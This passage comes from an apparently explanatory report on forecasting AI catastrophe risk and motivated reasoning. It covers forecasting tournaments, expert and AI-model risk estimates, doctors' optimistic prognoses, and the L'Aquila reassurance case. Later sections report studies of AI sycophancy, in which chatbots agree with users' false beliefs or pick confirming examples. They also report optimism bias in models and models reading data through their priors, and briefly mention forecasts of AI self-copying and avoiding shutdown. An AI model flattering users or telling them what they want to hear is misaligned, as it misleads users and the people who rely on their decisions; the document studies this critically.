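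By 2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Specialists had given this a probability of 8.6%, and superforecasters 2.3%. Across this and three other AI benchmarks, the average probability given to the actual outcomes was 24.6% among specialists and 9.7% among superforecasters.

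The forecasters' underestimates of AI progress could look like wishful thinking by people who preferred not to believe that powerful AI was close. The same forecasters were also too hopeful about green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median specialist had expected $3.50 and the median superforecaster $4.50. A wish for a safe and clean future would explain both errors, but so would assuming that AI would continue to progress at its earlier pace and taking green technology companies' targets too seriously.

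A survey of more worried people makes wishful thinking a less convincing explanation. Epoch AI, a research group, analysed forecasts that 421 people made about AI in 2025. Three quarters of them put the chance that human-level AI would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as extinction, above 10%, and half expected such AI by 2030. Yet their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but the true figure was $30.4 billion. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical, biological and nuclear risks from medium to high, which it did.

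These forecasters had not avoided alarming beliefs about AI. Epoch AI attributes their error about revenue mainly to how fast revenue grew. Many forecasters extrapolated a doubling or tripling each year, but revenue rose almost fivefold. The group was roughly right about several technical benchmarks and too high on one programming test. A general wish for slow progress would not produce this mix of results.

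The errors also do not show whose estimate of catastrophe is better. Specialists and superforecasters in the tournament were about equally accurate overall on the resolved questions, and the Institute found no significant correlation between people's short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk.

### Current estimates and what they measure

More recent estimates come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the results of the round that ended on June 10, 2026. The experts estimated the risk of AI causing a catastrophe that would kill more than 10% of humanity within five years. They did so for two scenarios, one in which progress is slow and AI remains a capable assistant, and one in which progress is rapid and AI matches or surpasses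 the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030.

In September 2026 the Institute also launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), which takes the median forecast of four leading AI models. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives AIRO's figures as of September 10 for a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the global population, with AI as the proximate cause. The table compares them with the median LEAP expert's forecasts.

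| By the end of | LEAP experts, slow progress | LEAP experts, rapid progress | LEAP experts, no condition | AIRO, no condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 0.3% | 0.47% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 2% | 6% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5% | 12.3% |

None of these figures estimates the probability of extinction. Civilisation might recover from a disaster that killed a tenth of humanity, and AI could permanently disempower people without killing anyone. For a catastrophe of the same size from *any* cause by 2100, the experts' median was 10%, and AIRO's was 19%. For a lower threshold, the median LEAP expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do at least $100 billion of damage, about thirty times their 2% for a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity.

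AIRO's four models also gave different estimates for 2050, ranging from 1.5% for Anthropic's Opus 5 to 7.5% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) explains that the Institute reruns the forecasts every week, so these figures can change. Each model does its own research on the web but may well find the same published forecasts as the others. All four models come from just two companies, so their median could preserve any bias they share.

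Asking more models wouldn't necessarily help. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 models one survey question about existential risk, and the middle 90% of their estimates lay between 3.5% and 15.8%. Human experts agree much less closely, but close agreement doesn't prove accuracy, because in b² + s²/N it makes s small and doesn't reduce b. On questions whose outcomes become known, Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found no significant difference between a team of the ten best AI forecasters and a team of ten professionals. A team of all 274 AI forecasters did much worse than the ten best.

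### Markets on people's own goals

A bias that forecasters share can remain in their combined forecast even when they learn the outcome within weeks and can gain by being right. On Manifold, a play-money prediction site, users can open markets about their own plans, such as "Will I finish my thesis draft by Friday?" *Crowds Believe in You* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) examines 6,150 of these markets, opened by 1,660 people. The final prices implied an average probability of 49.4%, but the outcomes happened 45.0% of the time, a gap of 4.4 percentage points. The gap was 0.9 points in markets about outside events, and 9.4 points in personal markets with final prices between 20% and 80%.

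The error appeared even in markets where the people who set the goals never traded, so they were not its main source. Nearly all the markets opened at 50%. During the first day, other traders pushed the prices of outside events down by an average of 4.5 points, towards the rate at which such events happen. They lowered the prices of people's goals by only 0.8 points, although those goals also failed more often than not.

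Traders may have shared the goal-setters' hopes. In 294 markets on something the person would not want, such as a relapse or an illness, the outcome happened 27.2% of the time and the average price was 27.7%. Bad outcomes were therefore not overpriced, which is what one would expect if hope caused the error. But lack of information could also explain the error, since strangers know little about a person except the stated goal and may treat it as evidence of what will happen. Traders who had dealt with the person before did no better or worse than strangers, which doesn't fit well with friendly feeling as the cause. Chen and colleagues regard the test of unwanted outcomes as exploratory and conclude that their data can't separate hope from lack of information.

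They then tried to correct later prices using the errors in earlier ones. This improved the Brier score by only 1.5%, too little to distinguish from no improvement. The formula for pooled error helps explain why. A shared error of 4.4 points adds only 0.044², or about 0.002, to the Brier score, which averaged 0.105 for the personal markets. Most of the inaccuracy came from traders' inability to tell which goals would succeed.

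An error of this size still matters in forecasts of catastrophe. If the evidence supports 10%, a downward shift of 4.4 points cuts the estimated risk almost in half. Forecasters of human extinction also have no past cases from which to learn a correction.

A closer parallel to the markets is a laboratory that announces it will solve a safety problem before releasing its next system. Outsiders who know little except the plan may rate its chances too highly, and pooling their opinions would not help much. On Manifold, the person's own trades accounted for 38% of the movement towards the right answer, often near the end. A laboratory's engineers similarly have the most useful information, but they may also most want to believe that the plan is working.

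### Better questions and better ways to pool

Taking the median is the simplest way to protect a combined forecast from a minority with motivated credences. In the tournament, it also improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over individual forecasters. But taking the median also discounts a minority with better information. If one engineer has found a hidden fault and reports 60% while nine colleagues report 10%, the median stays at 10%. Whoever pools the forecasts should therefore read the reasons behind the outlying ones before setting them aside.

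If the company knew which four engineers were motivated and would have reported 1% whatever the tests showed, it could exclude them and recover the evidence-based 10%. In practice, each side in an argument about p(doom) would want to exclude the other, and choosing whom to exclude would introduce a new bias.

Reciprocal scoring makes it possible to reward forecasters within weeks, without waiting to see whether the catastrophe happens. Organisers ask forecasters to predict the median estimate of another skilled group and pay those who come closest. A forecaster who wants to win has to consider what careful people would conclude from the evidence, and can't expect them to share the forecaster's private hopes. The method would also reveal mistakes like the one Karger and colleagues found, in which people overestimated others' concern about AI.

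However, reciprocal scoring rewards forecasters for matching the other group's forecast, whether or not it is accurate. If six of the ten engineers in that group have persuaded themselves that the risk is 1%, a forecaster scores best by predicting 1%, even if she knows that the evidence supports 10%. The method would work best if the two groups had different employers and different things to lose, but even then it could not detect a bias that both groups shared.

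Forecasters get some feedback from events on nearer-term questions. Harford points out that people can observe smaller losses of money or life, which may tell them something about larger ones. LEAP and AIRO both ask about such losses. In the 2023 follow-up, one of the leading candidate indicators was whether independent evaluators would find by 2030 that AI systems could copy themselves and avoid shutdown. But the participants' own forecasts implied that learning the answer would close only about 5% of the gap between the two groups.

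A nearer-term question is more useful if people say beforehand how its answer would change their credences. Suppose an engineer with a credence of 2% writes down that a particular test failure would raise it to 8%. If the test fails and the engineer still says 2%, colleagues can ask why. The engineer may have a good reason, such as a fault in the test, but can no longer decide after the failure that the test never mattered.

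Conditional questions can help forecasters find the source of a disagreement. Suppose two experts both accept LEAP's median figures of 2% by 2100 under slow AI progress and 10% under rapid progress, and for simplicity ignore anything in between. If one gives rapid progress a 20% chance and the other gives it 80%, their overall estimates are 3.6% and 8.4%. Averaging those estimates would hide that they agree completely about how dangerous each kind of progress would be. Once they know they disagree only about the pace of progress, they could look for evidence about that, which arrives much sooner than evidence about catastrophe. However, forecasters can still tilt their answers to conditional questions, and nobody can score those answers if the condition never comes true.

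The spread of denial inside an organisation needs a different remedy. Bénabou's model helps explain why organisations benefit from protecting dissenters in advance, even though everyone may want to silence them once the bad news arrives. Before any discussion, a safety team could guarantee that nobody would suffer for a high estimate, then collect written estimates and hide them from managers until everyone had answered. These steps would do most to protect people who privately think the risk is 10% but say 1%, and less for people who have come to believe it is 1%.

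Survey organisers could also ask separately what people hope will happen, which estimate they would be most comfortable believing, and what their credence actually is. Some of the football fans who predicted wins for their own teams may have been expressing loyalty, and a separate question about hopes would give them another way to express it. It would also let a group stay openly hopeful without changing the number its managers use.

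Researchers could test this by giving two randomly chosen groups of engineers the same safety reports and asking only one group about its hopes before asking for its credences. If that group's credences in catastrophe were higher, the questions about hopes probably removed some optimism. If the questions made no difference, the engineers might have had no motive, or their hopes might already have shaped how they read the reports. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would also need to vary what the engineers stood to gain from a low estimate.

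## How human advisers and AI assistants should respond

People who want a particular credence about a catastrophe often ask someone else to confirm it. The engineer might ask a colleague or a chatbot to agree that the risk is 2%. Even if a pragmatist is right that the engineer may hold that credence, it doesn't follow that an adviser may assert it. Doctors have long faced this problem, and AI companies now face it too.

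### What doctors predict and what they tell patients

For *Extent and determinants of error in doctors' prognoses in terminally ill patients*, Christakis and Lamont (2000) telephoned doctors who had just referred patients to five hospice programmes in Chicago and asked how long each patient would live. They compared the predictions, from 343 doctors about 468 patients, with the dates of death. The median patient lived 24 days. Only 20% of the predictions were accurate to within about a third, while 63% were too optimistic and 17% too pessimistic. On average, doctors predicted that patients would live 5.3 times as long as they did.

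A few very large errors can inflate an average like that. *A Systematic Review of Predictions of Survival in Palliative Care* (2016) reports a median prediction of 77 days, about three times the median survival. The review compared median predictions with median survival across a group of studies and found thirteen overestimates and five underestimates. In one study, doctors predicted a median of 25 days for patients who lived 111. Jerome Groopman, a professor at Harvard Medical School, cautioned in KevinMD (2012) that the Chicago patients were a very select group because they were moving from hospital to hospice. Doctors' optimism therefore seems common but not universal.

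The doctors gave these predictions to researchers, not to patients, so a wish to spare the patient's feelings can't directly explain the errors. Christakis and Lamont suspect that doctors become attached to the people they treat, and suggest asking a less involved doctor for a second opinion. They found that doctors who had known a patient longer made more errors. But the figure they give is a 12% rise in the odds of an overly pessimistic prediction for each extra year, which is poor evidence that affection makes doctors hopeful.

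Individual cases can be more convincing. Julia Smith, a hospice medical director, describes one in a commentary published with the study. She was treating a woman with advanced breast cancer who came into hospital with stomach bleeding. Smith told the woman and her husband she was optimistic about stopping the bleeding and, to avoid frightening the patient, didn't ask whether she would want resuscitation. That night the woman went into shock, and staff put her on a ventilator in intensive care. Her husband was devastated and angry. Smith concluded that her wish to be optimistic had prolonged the woman's dying.

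Lamont and Christakis (2001), in *Prognostic Disclosure to Patients with Cancer near the End of Life*, measured how far doctors would knowingly depart from their own estimates. They asked doctors for their best estimate of how long a patient would live and, about two minutes later, what they would tell the patient if the patient or family insisted on a figure. The table covers 300 patients.

| What the doctor would tell the patient | Share of patients | Doctors' own average estimate |
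|---|---|---|
| A longer survival than the doctor expected | 28% | 81 days |
| No figure | 23% | 92 days |
| The doctor's own estimate | 37% | 117 days |
| A shorter survival than the doctor expected | 12% | 128 days |

These are stated intentions, and doctors may behave differently at the bedside. The median patient lived 26 days, while the doctors' median estimate was 75 days and the median figure they said they would have given was 90. Their honest error was therefore larger than the change they intended to make. An adviser who never lies could still mislead people badly, and needs to check their estimate for wishful thinking before deciding how to present it.

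### Withholding, softening and giving a false number

An adviser who thinks a risk is 10% can withhold the number by saying "I'd rather not put a figure on it," and the listener will know they haven't had an answer. The adviser can also soften the number by saying "There's a real danger, but we'll probably come through," which is true but less informative than "10%". If the adviser instead gives a false number, such as "It's under 1%," the listener may use it in later decisions.

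Defenders of false hope say that a dying patient has few decisions left and may spend the remaining weeks more happily without knowing the truth. Critics mainly reply that patients near death do make important decisions. Lamont and Christakis cite a study of 917 people with advanced cancer in which those who were too optimistic about their prognosis often asked for treatments that most doctors would consider futile. Honesty may also do less emotional harm than doctors fear. Mack and Smith report that patients who remembered discussing the end of life with their doctors had no higher rates of depression or worry than other patients. This doesn't prove the discussions were harmless, since doctors may have chosen to have them with calmer patients.

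Some patients prefer not to know their prognosis, and many ethicists think they have a right not to be told. This right supports withholding a prognosis but not giving a false one. A patient who has chosen not to hear a prognosis can still ask for it later, but one who was given a false prognosis doesn't know there is anything left to ask. The right is weaker when other people depend on the information. For example, a pilot who continues to fly passengers can't claim a right not to know about a heart condition.

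Withholding a figure can also hint at what it is. The Chicago doctors expected an average survival of 92 days for patients they would tell nothing, compared with 117 days for those they would answer frankly. A patient who knew this could treat silence as bad news. An adviser can avoid such hints by asking whether the person wants a figure before working it out, or by following the same policy whether the news is good or bad.

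Softening is safest when the gentler words still give the person what they need. "Very unlikely" is a poor description of a 10% risk, because many people would think the risk is much smaller. Oncologists have a better method, which is to estimate a range. In *Disarming the guarded prognosis*, Stockler, Tattersall and colleagues (2005) asked specialists how long the worst-off 10% of similar patients would live, how long half would live, and how long the best-off 10% would live. The estimates were well calibrated for 102 patients with incurable cancer, 10% of whom died sooner than the worst-case estimate. A doctor who gives all three figures can be honest about the likely outcome and still show the patient what there is to hope for.

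### Reassurance before the L'Aquila earthquake

Public officials can falsely reassure a whole city. In early 2009, months of small tremors had frightened the people of L'Aquila in central Italy. On March 31, a national commission of experts on major risks met there. In a television interview recorded before the meeting, Bernardo De Bernardinis, deputy head of Italy's civil protection department, said scientists had told him there was no danger, because the tremors were releasing energy. He agreed with the interviewer that people could relax with a glass of wine. On April 6, a magnitude 6.3 earthquake killed 309 people. Some families said their relatives had stayed indoors because of the reassurance, when they would usually have gone outside after a strong tremor.

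In 2012 a court convicted De Bernardinis and six experts of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. The case was about what they had told the public, although newspapers around the world reported that Italy had jailed scientists for failing to predict an earthquake. In 2014 an appeals court acquitted the six experts and reduced De Bernardinis's sentence to two years, and Italy's highest court upheld both decisions the next year.

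"No danger" was numerically close to the truth, since Serafini and colleagues' comparison puts the chance of a large shock in those days at around one in a thousand. But the claim about energy was wrong, because a swarm of small tremors raises the chance of a large earthquake. Suppose someone in an old stone house had a one-in-fifty chance of dying if the earthquake came while they were asleep indoors, making their overall risk one in 50,000. Some people would have accepted that risk, while others would have slept in the car. An official could have said that a large earthquake was unlikely but more likely than in an ordinary week, and that people in old buildings should go outside after a strong tremor. This would have let residents decide for themselves without necessarily causing panic.

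### When a chatbot agrees with its user

AI assistants can also be sycophantic, meaning that they tend to tell users what they already believe or want to hear. This is partly because companies train models on people's ratings of their replies, and people often prefer replies that agree with them. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) cites a study in which users simply stated a false belief, and models from seven families agreed 63.7% of the time on average.

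Batista and Griffiths argue that such a chatbot can mislead even a perfectly rational user. Suppose a user thinks a technology is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. Reports about it are reassuring 60% of the time if it is safe and 40% of the time if it is dangerous, so each reassuring report should multiply the odds of safety by 1.5, and each alarming one should divide them by 1.5. The user guesses that it is safe, and the chatbot supplies 15 reassuring reports and 10 alarming ones, the proportions expected if the guess were right. If the user takes these for a fair sample, they become 88% confident that it is safe. Another user who guesses "dangerous" gets the opposite mix and becomes 88% confident that it is dangerous. Each is much more confident than before, but their average credence in safety is still 50%, so together they have learned nothing.

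Each user's only mistake in reasoning is trusting the chatbot to choose reports without regard to their guess. The chatbot can mislead them using only genuine reports. This is like the engineer's plan to read only reassuring articles, except that the chatbot makes the selection and the user may not know about it.

To test the idea, Batista and Griffiths recruited 557 people for a guessing game. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to work out the rule, which was that all three numbers were even. Over three rounds, they told a chatbot (OpenAI's GPT-5.1) their guess and how confident they were, and it showed them another sequence that fitted the rule. Someone who guessed "numbers increasing by two" might see 8, 10, 12, which fits the guess, or 2, 8, 14, which doesn't.

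| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Average change in confidence (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| At random from even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

A fifth group, whose chatbot had instructions to be enthusiastic and validating, found the rule 11.8% of the time. People using the ordinary chatbot did about as badly as those whose chatbot was told to confirm their guesses, and people who saw random sequences found the rule five times as often. Those who saw random sequences also lost much of their confidence. This was mostly appropriate, since about 70% of them still hadn't found the rule.

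The game was abstract, and most people finished it in a few minutes. People may hold on to beliefs about extinction more firmly than guesses about numbers. The comparison of confidence could also have been affected by missing data, since about 16% of the random-sequence group gave no final confidence rating, compared with 2% of those whose guesses the chatbot confirmed. But the experiment shows how a chatbot can make people more confident without bringing them closer to the truth, even if it gives them only true examples.

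### Testing AI models for optimism

An assistant that doesn't flatter its users could still have its own bias. In *OptimismBench*, Cho and Koshiyama (2026) tested 16 models from eight providers for optimism and pessimism, using 60 everyday scenarios about matters such as exams, business and health. In separate prompts, each model estimated the probability that someone would pass an exam, for example, and the probability that they wouldn't. The two answers should add up to 100%. The researchers subtract 100 from the sum and call a positive result optimistic and a negative one pessimistic. By this measure, 14 models were optimistic, with scores from 4.2 to 16.6 points. The other two, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, were pessimistic, with scores of −5.1 and −7.7.

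However, the score doesn't distinguish optimism from pessimism. A model that answers 70% for success and 40% for failure scores +10, but so does one that answers 40% for success and 70% for failure. A model that always answered 95% for success and 5% for failure would be very optimistic but score zero. A positive score shows only that a model tends to overrate whichever outcome the question mentions. Cho and Koshiyama acknowledge this about GPT-5.4-mini, whose average estimates for both success and failure were above 50%. Sonnet's negative score came mostly from low estimates of success, which looks more like real pessimism, but only if success and failure were about equally likely in the scenarios.

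This inconsistency could still matter to someone who wants a comfortable answer. A model with a score of +10 might say 15% when asked for the chance of a catastrophe, but 95% when asked for the chance of avoiding one, which implies a risk of only 5%. A worried user could choose the second question for reassurance, and a campaigner could choose the first to get the higher figure. Asking both questions would show that the answers add up to 110%.

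Cho and Koshiyama also compared eleven models before and after post-training, in which developers turn a system that predicts text into an assistant. Post-training lowered the score in all five pairs from the Qwen family and raised it in all four from the Llama family, by between 15 and 41 points. Developers' choices therefore seem to strongly affect how models estimate probabilities, even if the effect isn't exactly optimism. Warning GPT-5.4 that AI systems tend to be too optimistic lowered its estimates by 3.6 points, which Cho and Koshiyama count as about a third of its score of 10. When a scenario stated the relevant probability, the models repeated it and the inconsistency disappeared. An assistant may therefore do better to quote published estimates than to produce its own.

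The benchmark doesn't show whether any of these models is accurate about a catastrophe, because its scenarios have no known right answers. Developers have also since released newer models.

In *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, Yang (2026) tested several newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, with a method better suited to finding bias: giving them identical data under different descriptions. In one task, the models analysed 20,000 invented medical records to decide whether an exposure caused throat cancer. Yang described the exposure as alcohol in some runs, as a COVID-19 vaccine in others, and as "exposure X" in others. The models concluded most often that the exposure caused cancer when it was described as alcohol, which they already thought was a likely cause, and least often when it was described as a vaccine. Yang found the same pattern in a forecasting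 task about whether one state could successfully attack another.

This needn't be irrational, since a careful scientist would also want stronger evidence against a vaccine than against alcohol. But Yang points out that when a user asks what some data show, the answer may depend partly on the model's prior beliefs, and the user may have no way of telling. The models also sometimes analysed the data differently depending on how the data were described, most clearly in the medical task. If the engineer asked an assistant to interpret safety tests, the result might depend on how dangerous the assistant already believed the technology to be.

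### What Anthropic and OpenAI want their models to do

Both companies publish documents that bear on what an assistant should tell a frightened user. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes the character Anthropic wants its Claude models to have. The company hopes they will be "exceptionally helpful while also being honest, thoughtful, and caring about the world." It holds Claude to a stricter standard of honesty than most people hold themselves to, ruling out even white lies. Claude should also be calibrated, expressing neither more nor less confidence than it has. It may choose what to emphasise and put things compassionately, as long as this doesn't mislead anyone.

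On October 29, 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that more capable models need to use judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. The new version has five main values, three of which apply directly here. According to the summary in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty, care includes considering the circumstances of the people affected, and supporting human agency means helping people to understand, choose and act for themselves.

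Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage about users who might later regret what they ask for, such as help with an angry email. OpenAI wants the model to raise considerations the user may have overlooked and help them reflect. But the model shouldn't treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as a decision they have already made, because that risks paternalism.

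Mowshowitz regards OpenAI's document as a set of rules for action and Anthropic's as more concerned with character, but they lead to much the same advice for a user who wants a false number. Neither company wants its assistant to assert a figure it doesn't think the evidence supports, and neither document requires the assistant to press a figure on someone who would rather not hear it. Mowshowitz also complains that many of OpenAI's new examples have obvious answers and so don't help with hard cases. A frightened person asking for false comfort is a hard case, because honesty and care seem to require different replies. Both documents describe the companies' aims, and KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its current models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

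### A user who needs the risk to be under 1%

Suppose a user who can't sleep tells an AI assistant that they need to believe the risk of an AI catastrophe is under 1%, and asks it to confirm that the risk is that low.

If the assistant agrees with the user's figure, the user may feel better until they next see a headline with a higher one. They may also treat the agreement as evidence, thinking that a well-informed system reached the same view. But if the assistant would have agreed with whatever figure the user needed, its agreement is not evidence about the risk.

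A blunt correction, such as "No, experts say it's 5%", assumes a particular catastrophe and date, neither of which the user has specified. In the LEAP survey, the experts' median was 5% for 2100 but only 0.3% for 2030, so the user's "under 1%" could agree with the survey or be far below it. The correction also ignores the user's distress.

The assistant could refuse to give a number. That would be reasonable if the user had asked not to hear one, but this user asked for confirmation and would probably take a refusal to mean that the risk is higher than 1%.

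A better reply might read:

"I can't promise you it's under 1%, and it depends on what you mean. In a survey this June, the median AI expert put the chance of AI causing a disaster that kills more than a tenth of humanity at 0.3% by 2030 and 5% by 2100. Some well-informed people put it much lower and others much higher, and nobody has a track record on this question. You don't have to settle it tonight. You can hope we come through, and picture it, without being sure of the number. Are you making a decision that depends on this, or is it mostly keeping you awake?"

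This reply gives the user some real comfort, because the figure for the next few years is low, and it doesn't hide the higher figure for the century. It also keeps hope separate from the estimate, as Bovens and Pettit do. The user's answer to the question at the end should change what comes next. Someone who is mostly losing sleep may need to stop reading about AI at night, talk to a friend or see a doctor, and going over the forecasts again could make things worse. If the person seems at risk of harming themselves, getting them help comes before any discussion of probabilities.

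Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, define sycophancy as *unjustified* agreement and distinguish supporting a person emotionally from endorsing what the person believes. "It makes sense that this frightens you" offers support without endorsing any probability of catastrophe. They argue that models trained on users' immediate approval learn to confuse the two, because people tend to rate both highly.

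The user might then ask for a list of reassuring articles. The assistant can provide one, but should say that it chose the articles because they were reassuring, so they may not represent the evidence as a whole. The user might also want a sentence to repeat at bedtime, such as "We are going to be fine." Like writing a line in a play, writing this sentence isn't lying as long as both understand that the assistant isn't giving its opinion.

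### When other people depend on the answer

Private users can decide how much they want to hear. The engineer has less freedom if the same request concerns a safety decision. Suppose the evidence supports a risk of 5% to 15%, but the engineer asks an assistant to draft a memo that puts the risk under 1% and recommends against the 3-unit precaution. The precaution breaks even at 6%, so it looks wasteful at 1% but is worthwhile across most of the range the evidence supports.

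The assistant should give the range and show that the decision depends on where in it the risk lies. It shouldn't leave the range out, even if the engineer would find that easier, because the people who would suffer in a catastrophe still have an interest in an accurate estimate. It also shouldn't raise the estimate to make the company careful. Like the scientists in Jeffrey's reply to Rudner, it can report the probability and let the decision-makers weigh the loss. If the engineer insists on "under 1%", the assistant can offer to present that figure as the engineer's view, next to the evidence against it, but shouldn't write that the tests support it.

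The organisers of a forecasting panel want each member's own judgment. If a member asks for help in submitting 0.5%, the assistant could ask whether that is their actual credence or the figure they would prefer to believe. It could also ask what evidence would change their mind and present the best argument for a higher figure. Ideally, it would withhold its own estimate until the member has written theirs down. If half the panel adopted the assistant's number, their errors would be correlated, and pooling the forecasts would remove less of the error.

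Users can want a high number too. Suppose a campaigner thinks the chance that AI will kill everyone is nearer 5%, but asks for a leaflet that says 50% because people won't act on a small number. The assistant can write a forceful leaflet without the false figure. It could say that nobody would board a plane with a 5% chance of crashing, or quote a researcher whose estimate is 50% and explain that others disagree. The false figure may attract more attention, but readers who believed it might support a drastic countermeasure that was more dangerous than the original risk, and people who later found out about the exaggeration might ignore the next warning. An assistant would also be taking a side if it corrected frightened users who wanted a low number but helped alarmists exaggerate.

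### Paternalism, false precision and scale

A comforting lie is at least as paternalistic as an unwanted truth, because the assistant decides what the user may know and hides that it has done so. One objection to insisting on honesty is that an adult who asks for comfort should get it, and that an assistant has no business deciding that the truth would be better for them. This is a good reason not to lecture, and if someone doesn't want to discuss probabilities, the assistant should stop. Anderson and colleagues suggest letting users choose whether an assistant carries out requests, thinks a problem through with them or challenges them. They also want it to explain any disagreement briefly and let the user overrule it. A user can then overrule the assistant about what to discuss or do, but that doesn't oblige it to say something it thinks is false.

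When an assistant gives a number for an unprecedented event, it should say whose estimate it is quoting, what event and date the estimate covers, and how widely people disagree. A figure like 5% sounds more scientific than it is. Stockler's oncologists could check their ranges against many patients, but nobody can do that for extinction. AI models also disagree, as AIRO's four forecasts for 2050 did, so a user who heard only one model's figure would get an answer that depended heavily on which model they asked. Others will object that an honest assistant should therefore never give such numbers, but words like "unlikely" leave the listener to guess whether the speaker means 1% or 30%.

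The most serious worry is that a single AI model may mislead millions of people, whereas a doctor who is too hopeful misleads only their own patients. Suppose the evidence supports a 10% risk, and 200 officials in different cities must each decide on a precaution that is worthwhile only if the risk is above 8%. If each official consults a different human adviser, and the advisers' errors average zero with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, about a quarter of the officials will hear a figure below 8% and wrongly reject the precaution. If all 200 consult the same assistant, and it estimates the risk at 7%, they will all reject the precaution.

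Officials could reduce this danger by asking for the evidence behind an estimate and checking it with people who don't use the same assistant. Consulting a second AI model would help less if its developers had trained it on similar data and ratings. Developers can also test for sycophancy by giving an assistant the same evidence in two conversations, one with a user who needs the risk to be under 1% and another with a user who needs it to be above 50%. The replies might reasonably differ in tone and in what they discuss first, but the estimates should be the same.
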